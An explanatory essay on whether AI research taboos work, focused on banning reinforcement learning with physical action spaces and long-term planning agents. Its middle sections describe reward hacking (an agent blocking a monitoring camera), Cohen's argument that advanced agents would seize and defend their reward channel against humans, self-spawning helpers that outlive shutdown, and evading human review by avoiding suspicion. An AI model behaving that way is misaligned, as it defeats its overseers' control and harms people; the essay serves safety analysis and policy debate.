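# Taboos on research directions in AI: their cost, effectiveness and enforcement

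## What a research taboo is and how to judge one

A research taboo is a shared norm that nobody should do a certain line of research. People enforce it mainly through disapproval. Colleagues think less of anyone who does the work, journals reject the papers, and funders and employers go elsewhere. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence want similar taboos in their own field, under which some kinds of AI system would be off-limits even as research. A scientist who built such a system in a university laboratory would break the taboo even with no plan to sell or release it.

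Proposals differ on which systems these are. One candidate is an agent that learns by trial and error to act directly on the physical world. The fear behind it applies to trial-and-error learners in general. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, by researchers who work on the problem, argues that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced one. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, pleads instead with the people building self-improving AI. The question also comes up in less dramatic settings. Katie Shilton, an information scientist who chaired an ethics committee in computing, said in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2021) that AI work increasingly raised the question "Should this kind of research even be a thing?" Her examples included facial recognition and location tracking.

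### Taboos and their neighbours

Schneider's *A case for AI taboos* is about manners in using chatbots, but its general point that cultures draw taboos around risks without legislation or decree also applies to research. Horizons quotes the Austrian science historian Ulrike Felt, who describes taboos as "implicit instructions for how we should act", and concludes that a topic people argue about in public is not a taboo, however much resistance it meets. A research taboo in AI fits that definition only loosely, because it forbids building a system rather than discussing it, and its advocates can write the norm down and campaign for it. It is still a taboo because people enforce it through disapproval rather than through the courts.

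A law has an official text, and the state punishes whoever breaks it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for a person and a "corporate death penalty" for a company. The bill is not law; both chambers' versions are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

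The European Union does have prohibitions in force, and they mostly leave research alone. Since February 2025, as a German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has forbidden companies to market or use certain systems, for instance software that infers employees' emotions at work. The Act exempts systems that people develop and run solely for scientific research. A taboo on emotion recognition would therefore reach into the laboratory, where the Act largely stops. (Not entirely: *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that ordinary scientific publication can trigger the Act's obligations.)

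A moratorium is an agreed stop to a line of research for a set time or until some condition is met. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a different American bill, quotes a call for each type. Signatories of an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, for at least six months. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. A taboo has no such end point, and nobody has the authority to lift it.

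A research taboo applies when somebody decides what to build, which is earlier than a red line, which limits how a system may behave or how people may use it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* gives the example of an AI agent that must not spy on people through a webcam, even where spying would help with a user's legitimate request. A developer can respect that red line and still train any agent by any method, as long as the agent doesn't spy through the webcam.

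Publication norms apply later, once the work exists, and govern what researchers release and when. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) cites the "staged release" of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had already built and then released in steps.

Finally, a company's own promise binds it only as long as it chooses to keep it. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House to apply safety measures voluntarily. *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, notes that the accord specifies no means of enforcing those commitments.

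The categories overlap. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) recommends a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research explicitly aimed at building conscious AI, and suggests that funders could start by refusing to fund such projects. If funders did that and researchers came to share the attitude, the field would have a taboo before any government agreed to a moratorium.

### A robot arm that stacks boxes

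The proposals depend on a few technical terms, all of which a robot arm can illustrate. The arm stands beside a table, with a camera overhead. Ten times a second, its software reads the camera image and sends a command to each motor. The set of commands the software can choose from is its action space. A chess program's action space is the legal moves, and a language model's is words. The arm has a physical action space because its commands move things in the world without a person carrying them out.

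Engineers can limit the actions a robot can take. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) mentions limits on a robot's range of motion and motor angles. If a command breaks these limits, it is rejected or an external controller takes over. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* (2021) presents a method that uses known constraints, such as collisions and joint limits, to build a safe action space for the robot to learn in.

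The arm first learns from demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. A person steers it through stacking boxes a few hundred times, and the software records each image together with the command the person gave. Training then adjusts the software until it gives the recorded command for each recorded image. If π(a|s) is the probability that the software gives command a given image s, training raises the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. This average doesn't measure whether the boxes get stacked, so software that perfectly copied a clumsy demonstrator would get a perfect score.

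The next step is reinforcement learning (RL). The person stops using the recordings and defines a reward, a number the computer calculates after each attempt, which is 1 if the camera detects one box on top of another and 0 if it does not. The arm tries variations on what it already does. Training makes the commands that preceded a reward more probable and the others less so, and over thousands of attempts the software moves towards the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. The Conversation traces the underlying problem to the pathologist William Thompson, who wondered in 1933 how to divide patients between two untested treatments so as to cure the most people. The actions were his choices of treatment, and the reward was a cured patient.

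Training on reward can lead the arm to a faster way of stacking that no demonstrator thought of, but it can also lead to behavior nobody wanted. If the camera judges depth badly, for example, an arm that dangles one box above another might get the same reward of 1 as an arm that stacks them, and training would reinforce the dangling just as readily. A taboo on RL with physical action spaces would forbid training the arm on reward but still allow training it on demonstrations.

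### Four questions

The same four questions apply to any such norm, in AI or elsewhere. What exactly is off-limits, and how clear is the boundary? Who penalizes a breach? What is lost by abstaining? Did people abstain?

A taboo should be sharply defined because a researcher has to know whether a project falls under it before starting. Action spaces are easier to define sharply than superintelligence. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) observes that an action space is well defined when developers build a system, whereas the states of the world that an agent might meet are hard to define or observe. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence covers systems that show certain capabilities or that someone could easily modify to show them, and a developer may learn whether a system qualifies only after training it. Their bill relies on proxies. According to The Standard, its temporary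 pause covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that can be checked by counting. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on "precursor characteristics" such as a capacity to deceive humans, which needs a good deal of interpretation.

A taboo that depends on intent also has an unclear boundary, since a laboratory could escape a ban on research "explicitly aimed" at conscious AI by describing its aims differently. The World Economic Forum piece says red lines should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and universal, but admits that some of its own examples don't meet this standard. For example, what counts as effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

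A formal regime can appoint someone to settle doubtful cases. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for a body that interprets the boundary between controlled and prohibited research and moves it when conditions change. A taboo has no such body, so thousands of people have to draw the line in roughly the same place without asking anyone. One way to manage this is to forbid more than necessary. Schneider gives the example of idolatry, where some traditions forbid all statues. That line is easy to recognise, but it also rules out many statues that nobody worships.

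A sanction is whatever a person or group loses by breaking the norm: publication, funding, collaborators, a job, a reputation. Schneider thinks that a taboo without consequences does not function, and evidence from outside AI suggests that much of a taboo's effect comes from the mere expectation of consequences. *Forbidden knowledge*, which draws on interviews with 41 academic researchers, finds that the limits on science arise in everyday practice, where scientists use stories of past controversies to justify what they don't study. Fear of punishment can also be far more common than willingness to punish. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, almost all respondents worried about social sanctions if they voiced their own empirical beliefs, and tenured professors worried as much as untenured ones, yet most respondents opposed punishing peers over such beliefs. The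 survey covered nearly 500 academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds* (2024).

It is unclear how far this applies to AI. The psychologists feared the consequences of stating certain conclusions, and a university had little to gain if they did. But an employer that profits from a forbidden AI system may reward an engineer for breaking the taboo. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* also notes that informal constraints are hard to see, whereas formal rules are visible and open to political change. A mistaken taboo could therefore be hard to repeal.

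### Cost

The cost of a taboo is the benefit that people forgo even after turning to substitutes, plus the useful research that the norm discourages by mistake, plus the expense of enforcing it. A substitute is a permitted method that delivers some of the same benefit as the forbidden one. Suppose the reward-trained arm stacks 100 boxes an hour and the arm that only imitates stacks 90. Under a taboo on the reward stage, people would forgo 10 boxes an hour, not 100. For a task that no human can demonstrate, imitation might deliver almost nothing, and people would forgo nearly the whole benefit.

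This is why a list of wonderful applications does not show what we lose by keeping a taboo. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson describe a future in which machines do dangerous and repetitive jobs and give elderly and disabled people more autonomy, but only the benefits that need the forbidden method count against the taboo. Ralston points to substitutes when he argues that specialised systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold and self-driving cars, can save lives without self-improving AI. However, a self-driving car acts through a physical action space, which may bring it close to something another person would make taboo. The loss seems easier to judge for conscious AI, because *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* finds its benefits unclear.

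Research lost by mistake is the hardest part to estimate. Partnership on AI lists opportunity cost and curtailed inquiry among the risks of its own recommendations, which are much milder than a taboo. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), Cory Clark doubts that scholars can accurately predict how a finding will affect society, and says that nobody knows the true consequences of suppressing one. By the same reasoning, the benefits lost by abandoning a line of research are also hard to foresee.

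A taboo seems to require less enforcement than a legal ban. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers among the possible ways to enforce a research ban. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, favours prohibiting work on more powerful and efficient algorithms but concedes that no law can stop AI scientists from thinking.

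### Effectiveness

A taboo's effectiveness is how much it reduces or delays the forbidden work, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose 100 laboratories could build a system and 5 do so despite a taboo. The taboo prevented 55 projects if 60 laboratories would otherwise have built the system, but only 1 if 6 would have. In both cases 95 laboratories abstain, so the number of abstainers does not measure effectiveness.

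If nobody wanted to do a kind of research, its absence is not evidence of a taboo. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers said that most of them, like most chemists and biologists, have no interest in building weapons from their science. If that is right, most of them would have avoided AI weapons with or without a norm. The lack of interest may well come from an older taboo. For example, chemists trained in a profession that despises chemical weapons may never be tempted to build them. That makes it harder to compare behaviour with and without a norm, because a taboo that succeeds completely also removes the visible signs of its success. Better evidence comes from cases where somebody had the motive, money and skill to do the work, and held back when the norm arrived.

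The same caution applies to praise for historical examples. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* says the voluntary moratorium on certain genetic-engineering experiments was effective and universally observed, and links it to the Asilomar conference. Even if all biologists kept to the agreement, that would not show how many dangerous experiments they would otherwise have run.

Forbidden work can also move to other countries or private firms, or continue in secret, instead of stopping. Counting only published papers will miss this displacement. If a taboo ends ten university projects and eight of them restart inside companies, it has prevented two. Stigma may also change who does the remaining work. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* predicts that if being an AI researcher became as shameful as being a eugenicist, those sensitive to social pressure would largely leave.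 The people still working would then be those who care least what others think of them, so a norm that works by disapproval would have less influence on them.

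## Reinforcement learning with physical action spaces

The proposal is that nobody should use reward to train a system whose outputs move things in the physical world without a person in between. It has no standard text or recognised author, but two published ideas are similar. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by a critic of such limits, describes a suggestion that AI should learn only from data, without RL, and have no robotic arms or other means of acting directly on the outside world. People would review the system's answers and carry them out themselves. This would also rule out robots trained only by imitation. The Conversation raises the possibility of banning long-range planning by systems that use a great deal of computing power and operate around people. That ban would apply whether or not the system has a body, but it would not cover a robot that plans only a few seconds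 ahead.

A model can produce text or physical actions, and it can learn with or without reward. A taboo on RL with physical action spaces forbids one of these four combinations. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of existing text, while ChatGPT also learned to produce text that earns reward, according to *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview with an AI safety researcher. In robotics, the open-source model OpenVLA (2024) learned from recorded demonstrations. *π∗0.6*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), describes a model that also learns from reward while it practises on real robots.

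| | Motor commands | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reward | π∗0.6: forbidden | ChatGPT: allowed |
| Training by imitation only | OpenVLA: allowed | GPT-3: allowed |

The line between the two rows is blurrier than the table suggests. Imitation training raises the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. Now let the box-stacking arm make its own attempts, and write R for the reward, 1 or 0, that each one earns. The simplest RL method adjusts the software in the direction of

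average of R × ∇ log π(a|s),

where ∇ marks the direction in which the software's parameters must change to raise log π(a|s) fastest. The zero wipes out every failed attempt, and what is left is imitation training on the arm's own successes. An engineer could run RL and call it imitation with a straight face.

Physical Intelligence's method is close to this border. It estimates the "advantage" of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the total reward the system can expect from situation s and Q(s,a) is the total it can expect after taking action a there. The model learns to produce actions conditional on these estimates, so that its operators can then request actions with a high advantage. A workable taboo would have to be based on where the behaviour came from rather than what the method is called. It would allow a system to copy what people did, but not to learn from a score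 of what its own actions led to.

### The argument for the taboo

The case for a taboo has four parts. Training on reward produces an agent that picks actions for their effect on reward. If the agent is capable enough, it may learn that controlling the reward signal yields more reward than doing the job. Physical actions give it the means to take control of the signal, and they can do irreversible harm. Other methods supply most of the benefit, so giving this one up sacrifices little.

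*MONA* (2025) describes a toy environment, a grid usually of sixteen cells, in which an agent earns a point for every box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and the episode ends as soon as the camera detects a box going in. With two boxes on the grid, an agent that leaves the camera unblocked earns 1. An agent that first parks a box in front of the camera can push both boxes in and earn 2. The designers' private scoring gives plus one for the first box and minus one for each further box, so this second agent scores 0 by their measure. Reward training favours blocking the camera because it earns more reward, and the agent doesn't need to understand what a camera is to learn to do it.

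This kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, is usually a nuisance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most examples in earlier research are benign and that designers can typically fix the problem by changing the objective. If a laundry robot learned to hide unfolded shirts from its camera, its designers would replace the camera or change the reward. But Marklund et al. argue that pursuing a fixed objective about consequences tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. To explain how the nuisance becomes a catastrophe, one has to explain why a capable agent would stop its designers from fixing the problem.

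### A camera pointed at a box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) is the most explicit attempt at such an explanation. Its example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The example deliberately gives the designers a perfect measure of what they want, so a bad measure can't explain what follows.

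Call the number on the box b and the number the camera sees c. The agent starts without a model of the real world, because nobody can write one, and has to work out from experience where its reward r comes from. One hypothesis is r = b, which Cohen calls the distal model. The other is r = c, the proximal model. As long as nothing has come between the camera and the box, b and c have always been equal, so both hypotheses fit the history perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the evidence then leaves their relative odds where they started:

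P(r = c | history) / P(r = b | history) = P(r = c) / P(r = b).

Years of accurate rewards for good work don't move the agent closer to the intended interpretation. To separate the hypotheses, it has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The reward is then 1, which refutes the distal model because that model predicted 0.4. No experiment can refute the proximal model in the same way, because the reward does arrive through the camera.

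The argument that this leads to disaster relies on six assumptions. Cohen goes through them in the interview and in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

He first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. He gives the example of an agent that talks to depressed patients, which could hardly outperform a human therapist without forming theories about what causes a patient's depression and what might relieve it.

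The agent must also plan rationally about what is worth finding out. Suppose it gives the proximal model probability p, could gain g extra reward per step by controlling the camera, has T steps left and would lose k reward by running the test. Testing is then worthwhile when roughly

p × g × T > k.

If p is one in a billion and five steps remain, the left side is at most five billionths, so the agent should continue its task. If p = 0.01, g = 0.6 and a million steps remain, the left side is 6,000.

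Two more assumptions keep p from being tiny and k from being large. The agent must not have a strong built-in bias against the proximal model, and it must have an easy way to test that model. Cohen concedes that a chess program would not meet these assumptions. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler theory than one about a planet with a computer simulating a chess game, and it's hard to see what experiment a program could run by moving chess pieces. But an agent that does economically useful work in the world needs detailed knowledge of cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

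The last two assumptions are that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything theoretically possible, including permanently seizing control of its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents such as humans. Even with the piece of paper in place, the agent would keep going, because it could always spend more energy on raising the chance of maximum reward from, say, 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ by defending the camera against comets. This would put it in conflict with people, who need some of that energy to grow food.

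Fin, one of the interviewers, asked why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory so that the reward always reads 1, which would be easier. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off the next day, so an agent that cares about long-run reward would also have to secure the computer. Fin's co-host Luca suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But the designers would have to send that message through some signal too, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the theory that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button, which again fits everything it has observed. Cohen allows that enough such tricks might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like people to look into this.

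Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether capable agents will always find such shortcuts. Cohen's essay rejects their remedy for agents that tamper with the inputs to their reward function, because it works only in a known environment, so the designers would need to supply a perfect model of the world.

Cohen's argument, if it works, supports a taboo on some reward-trained agents, but it offers little reason to single out those that act physically. Its only assumption about what an agent can do is that it has a rich action space, which need not be physical. His estimate of at least a 39% chance of catastrophe, which comes from adding up guesses he calls optimistic, covers all advanced agents, with or without bodies. He limits his claim to AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and he doesn't expect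 merely human-level AI to pose an existential risk except by helping to build something stronger.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The best-known objection, from Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", is that reward shapes a system without becoming what the system pursues. In the interview's analogy, RL may be closer to a breeder picking the best performer from each litter than to the usual picture of a trainer giving treats to a dog that wants more of them. After many generations, the breeder's dogs herd sheep superbly without knowing the criterion they were selected for.

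A commenter under the Alignment Forum copy of *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* adds that an agent could understand the shortcut and still decline it. For example, a monk may know that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and would change what he wants, and he may refuse them for that reason.

Cohen answers by imagining an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what scores points, then do more of that. This means treating the score as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent behaves the same way whether we say that it "wants reward" or "wants to succeed, and learns from the reward what success is". Cohen expects the agent to consider this strategy elsewhere once it has proved useful in new games. He thinks people resist the drug-like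 shortcut because evolution built many of our goals directly into the brain, whereas a pure reinforcement learner has no such goals.

Turner's objection seems right for present-day robots. A robot can fold shirts without any theory of where its reward comes from, and Cohen grants that narrow tasks may not need one. His reply is stronger for a general-purpose robot that gets a new job every morning and has to learn from feedback what counts as done. Even then, it shows only that the agent must learn from the score, not that it would seize the score given the chance, which the monk refuses to do.

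Even if reward never becomes the goal, reward training can still produce cheating, because it reinforces any trick that earns reward. But a system without foresight can only learn tricks that it stumbles on during training. It could learn to block a camera by doing so a thousand times, but it cannot practise taking over the world that way. If Turner is right about advanced agents too, the taboo would mostly prevent petty cheating, which is a much weaker reason to close a field.

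*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* predicts that agents that learn mainly from their own experience will be like human sociopaths, cooperating while it serves their interests and otherwise indifferent to whether people live or die. Its author works full-time on RL systems that learn a model of the world. The worry doesn't depend on cameras and boxes, or on the agent having a body.

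### What a body adds

Learning by trial and error can be dangerous when the actions are physical. Software that learns purely from reward has no reason to avoid a terrible action until it has tried that action or something like it, so a car would have to hit a pedestrian to learn not to. Unlike in a game, nobody can undo the collision by restarting. A sufficiently strong machine can also do damage before anyone can switch it off. Good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would behave, a problem that applies to long-term planners in general.

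The main objection to the taboo is that an agent doesn't need a body to do harm. It can break into computers, move money or persuade people to act for it, and the incidents with software agents in 2026 involved no robots. Cohen gives two examples that involve only text actions. In one, two rival AIs compete for influence by showing text to humans and trying to win their trust. In the other, an agent runs code to create a "helper" that keeps seizing resources after someone has switched the original off. A taboo that stops a laundry robot but allows an agent that can write and run any program seems to restrict the less dangerous of the two.

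Defenders can reply that the body was only a rough marker, and that what matters is what the training rewards. Take two systems that design fusion reactors. The first earns reward when expert reviewers think a design is good. The second earns reward when engineers build the reactor and it produces power. Both can affect the world, since someone may build the first system's reactor too. But only the second system's training selected designs for what happened when they were built, so it would have favoured a design that earned its reward by getting the meter reader bribed, if training had produced one.

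*AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces* defends the same idea using AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo never arranges its stones to spell out a death threat so that its opponent resigns, although the moves are legal. The essay argues that even infinite computing power wouldn't make it try, because its model of the game doesn't include a human who could be frightened. The essay conjectures that a system will try to affect the physical world only if people reward it for physical effects from the start.

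*MONA* turns this into a training method. An overseer approves or disapproves of each action in advance, based on where the overseer expects it to lead, and the agent optimises for the immediate approval alone. For the grid with the camera, *MONA* simulates the overseer by computing the best policy under the designers' private scoring, which is to push in one box and stop, so the agent earns nothing by blocking the camera. Cohen thinks that methods of this kind, in which an agent learns from a person's estimate of how promising each action is, produce an agent that does what that person would have thought best, which makes it about as capable and as safe as an imitator.

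The reply has two limits. Rewarding an agent for looking good to a judge also rewards it for fooling the judge. The verdict also reaches the agent through something physical, such as a keyboard, so an agent that plans for good verdicts over the next million steps has the same reason to seize the keyboard as it had to seize the camera. Rewarding appearances therefore protects us only if the agent also gives very little weight to anything beyond the next verdict.

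Defenders of this taboo can rescue their argument by replying that the type of reward is what matters, but they then give up physical action as the dividing line. A taboo based on reward type would forbid a trading program that earns reward from monthly profits and allow a robot arm that earns reward from a person's approval of each movement.

A text agent needs a person to carry out its suggestions, and that person can refuse bad ones. This is a real safeguard against ordinary systems, but Cohen considers it worthless against the dangerously advanced ones that his argument is about. Such an agent would already have to avoid suspicion to gain power, so a check that stops only suspicious-looking actions adds almost nothing.

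### Hard cases for "physical"

Simulation is the most important borderline case, because whether the taboo covers it determines how much useful research is lost. Suppose a team trains the software for a walking robot entirely in simulation and then copies it onto the real machine. Software whose outputs moved nothing physical during training now moves a heavy robot around a room full of people.

The AlphaGo argument favours an exemption. If the simulated world contains no camera, programmers or power supply, nothing in training rewards the system for interfering with them. But a good simulator for robots copies the real world as closely as possible, and Cohen expects developers to give advanced agents ready-made models of the real world anyway. The exemption also becomes meaningless if the robot keeps learning from reward after it leaves the simulator, because the reward then comes from real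 sensors. A sensible version would allow training in simulation as long as all learning stops before the software controls a motor. Cohen notes that an agent that has stopped learning can't run experiments on where its reward comes from, but he doubts that many developers would give up continual learning without a good reason.

In industrial control, by contrast, the taboo looks too broad. The Conversation lists new designs for fusion reactors among the successes of RL, and the taboo clearly allows these, since a design is a document. But it would forbid software that sets the magnet currents in a running reactor or opens the valves of a chemical plant. Such a controller might have a few dozen settings, and engineers can put a hard limit on each. It can wreck the plant, but it can't hide a camera or recruit an accomplice, so the assumption of a rich action space probably fails. The remaining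 danger is an industrial accident, for which engineers have other precautions.

A taboo could exempt systems with a short list of bounded settings, but someone would have to decide how short the list must be. Power grids are a hard case, because a few switches can black out a country.

Whether the taboo forbids a self-driving car depends on how the car was trained, which passengers can't see. A car that learned only by imitating human drivers is allowed. If its maker then improves it by rewarding smooth, collision-free trips, the car becomes forbidden, even if it drives more safely. Defenders of the taboo have to accept this result or appeal to the long run. But a car that optimises one short trip at a time would gain little reward from an experiment whose benefits arrive next year, so the case against it is much weaker than the case against a fleet controller that earns reward for the company's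 results over a decade.

Agents that output text are the hardest case for a taboo on physical action spaces. Suppose a language model trained with reinforcement learning writes instructions for a laboratory. If a technician does the pipetting, the system is allowed, because a person carries out the action. If the lab buys a pipetting robot that takes typed commands, the same words become motor commands, though the model has not changed. The developer may not know this has happened, since a customer could have connected the robot. This is a serious weakness, because developers are supposed to be able to specify an action space when they build a system. Either a taboo that applies at the training stage has to count text as physical whenever a machine might act on it, or the taboo has to apply to whoever connects the machine.

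An agent that hires people is still allowed, however much it accomplishes. It could pay one contractor to collect a parcel and another to install its contents, and people would carry out every movement. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a related point about route-planning apps such as Google Maps and Waze. They only give advice, but so many drivers follow it that traffic patterns change across whole cities. If people follow an agent's instructions without thinking, the phrase "with no person carrying them out" excludes very little danger.

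*AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes drawing the line at the length of an action sequence instead. It argues that a few harmless actions in combination are still low-risk, but that nobody can be certain about a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions, so society should prohibit those. This rule covers the text agent that hires people, because it applies whether or not a system controls motors. But it is harder to apply to robots, because someone must first decide how much counts as a single action. A robot arm that receives ten commands a second carries out 1,200 of them in a two-minute attempt at stacking boxes, while a plan of 1,200 emails would be far more alarming.

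### What robotics would lose

In 2019, a taboo against letting reward-trained software control real machines would have held back very little work in practice, because hardly anyone could do this well. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* described RL at the time as "still restricted to simulation" or to recommendations for systems that people operated.

By November 2025 that had changed. Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The company first trained a general model with offline RL, which learns from stored data instead of fresh attempts. It then ran the model on a particular task and collected the robot's own attempts, along with corrections from people who stepped in while it was working. It used this experience to update its estimates of which actions help, then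 trained the model again. Physical Intelligence reports that the result can fold laundry in real homes, reliably assemble boxes and make drinks on a professional espresso machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

How much of the benefit would survive under a taboo depends on whether speed or failure rate matters more. Suppose a robot finishes 10 boxes an hour without the full method and more than 20 with it. The substitute then delivers less than half the output. If the full method instead cuts failures from 20% of attempts to 10%, the success rate is 80% without it and 90% with it, so the substitute delivers about 89% of the successes. A laundry could make up for slow robots by buying more of them, but that wouldn't lower the failure rate, which matters if each failure ruins a customer's shirt.

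These figures probably overstate the loss, because they come from the company that developed the method and describe some of its hardest tasks. The method also includes human corrections, a form of demonstration that the taboo would still allow. A fair test would compare a robot trained with the full method to one that received as many hours of human correction but no reward. Still, it seems doubtful that substitutes supply most of the benefit for difficult manual work. That is more plausible for tasks that people can demonstrate well and where speed isn't important.

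Some researchers would rather keep RL and restrain it. A common technique adds a penalty when the system drifts from a trusted policy, usually one that imitates people. The system then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the trusted policy, KL measures how far the system's behaviour π departs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If this worked reliably, a taboo could permit RL on a short leash, and much of the lost performance might come back. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows, however, that the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the trusted policy is itself a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. That result concerns advanced agents, so the leash may be perfectly adequate for a robot that makes coffee. Cohen and colleagues also discuss short planning horizons, risk aversion and other ways to avoid the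 problem, along with their biggest concerns about each.

The remaining substitute is to keep people in the loop, but the loss from doing so grows as the machines improve. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The essay also recalls "advanced chess", in which people played with computer assistance. At first the grandmasters chose most of the moves, but around 2007 games were increasingly lost through the human partner's mistakes, sometimes mouse slips. The essay grants that RL is terrible for learning anything complex from scratch, but calls it "the least bad way to learn how to control something complex", which is mostly what robotics involves.

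No reliable figure exists for how much money depends on the forbidden method. Total investment in robotics would overstate it, because a robot trained by imitation needs the same arms, cameras and customers. The relevant part is the investment that pays off only if robots outperform their demonstrators. There is no good count of the groups involved either, but the bibliography of *Z-1* (2026), a paper on making RL more efficient for vision-language-action models, gives a rough idea of the effort. It credits π∗0.6 to more than 35 people and lists a successor, π0.7, from 2026. If *Z-1* and similar work make the reward stage cheaper, smaller laboratories will be able to afford it, and more careers will come to depend on it.

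On this evidence, the field does not appear to be abstaining. When their paper was new, the researchers who wrote The Conversation's article hoped that so few people were trying to build very advanced reinforcement learners that "maybe they could be persuaded to pursue safer directions". In his essay, Cohen is much less hopeful about voluntary restraint. Even on his optimistic assumptions, he gives only a 3% chance that, without laws, fewer than ten people, companies or AIs would ever run dangerously advanced agents without trying to avoid the problem. He gives laws a 20% chance of working.

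A commenter on *What could a policy banning AGI look like* suggests it might be possible to ban a training environment that people have hardly tested yet. Training robots in real homes and on real espresso machines is already past that stage. To enforce the taboo today, a reviewer would have to reject papers for using a method that visibly makes robots work better, and the authors could take the same work to a company that would pay them for it.

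## Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, proposes forbidding some long-term planning agents (LTPAs), whether or not they have robot bodies: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024). The lead author, Michael Cohen, also made the argument about the camera and the magic box. His co-authors were the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

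They define an LTPA as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever one it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. It need not receive rewards or control motors. RL agents that work towards distant rewards are the main example, and the camera argument applies to them directly, but any long-range goal creates a similar incentive. For example, an agent told by a company to maximise profits until 2040 will fail if somebody switches it off in 2027. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a plan for taking control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time, so an agent that is bad at long-range planning would also be bad at taking control.

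In a 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Cohen conceded that some long-term planning agents would be harmless and some even "magnificent". He objects that nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but wouldn't. He would relax the rules once researchers could verify that an agent was safe, so he is asking for a moratorium with no fixed end rather than a permanent ban.

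### How capable is too capable?

Takayuki Osogami, an IBM researcher, quotes the article's test in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. A system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it with enough resources that it could show dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has demonstrated them. In the interview, Cohen said a government might apply this test by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, estimating the computing power and type of training that could produce them, and forbidding LTPAs above that level.

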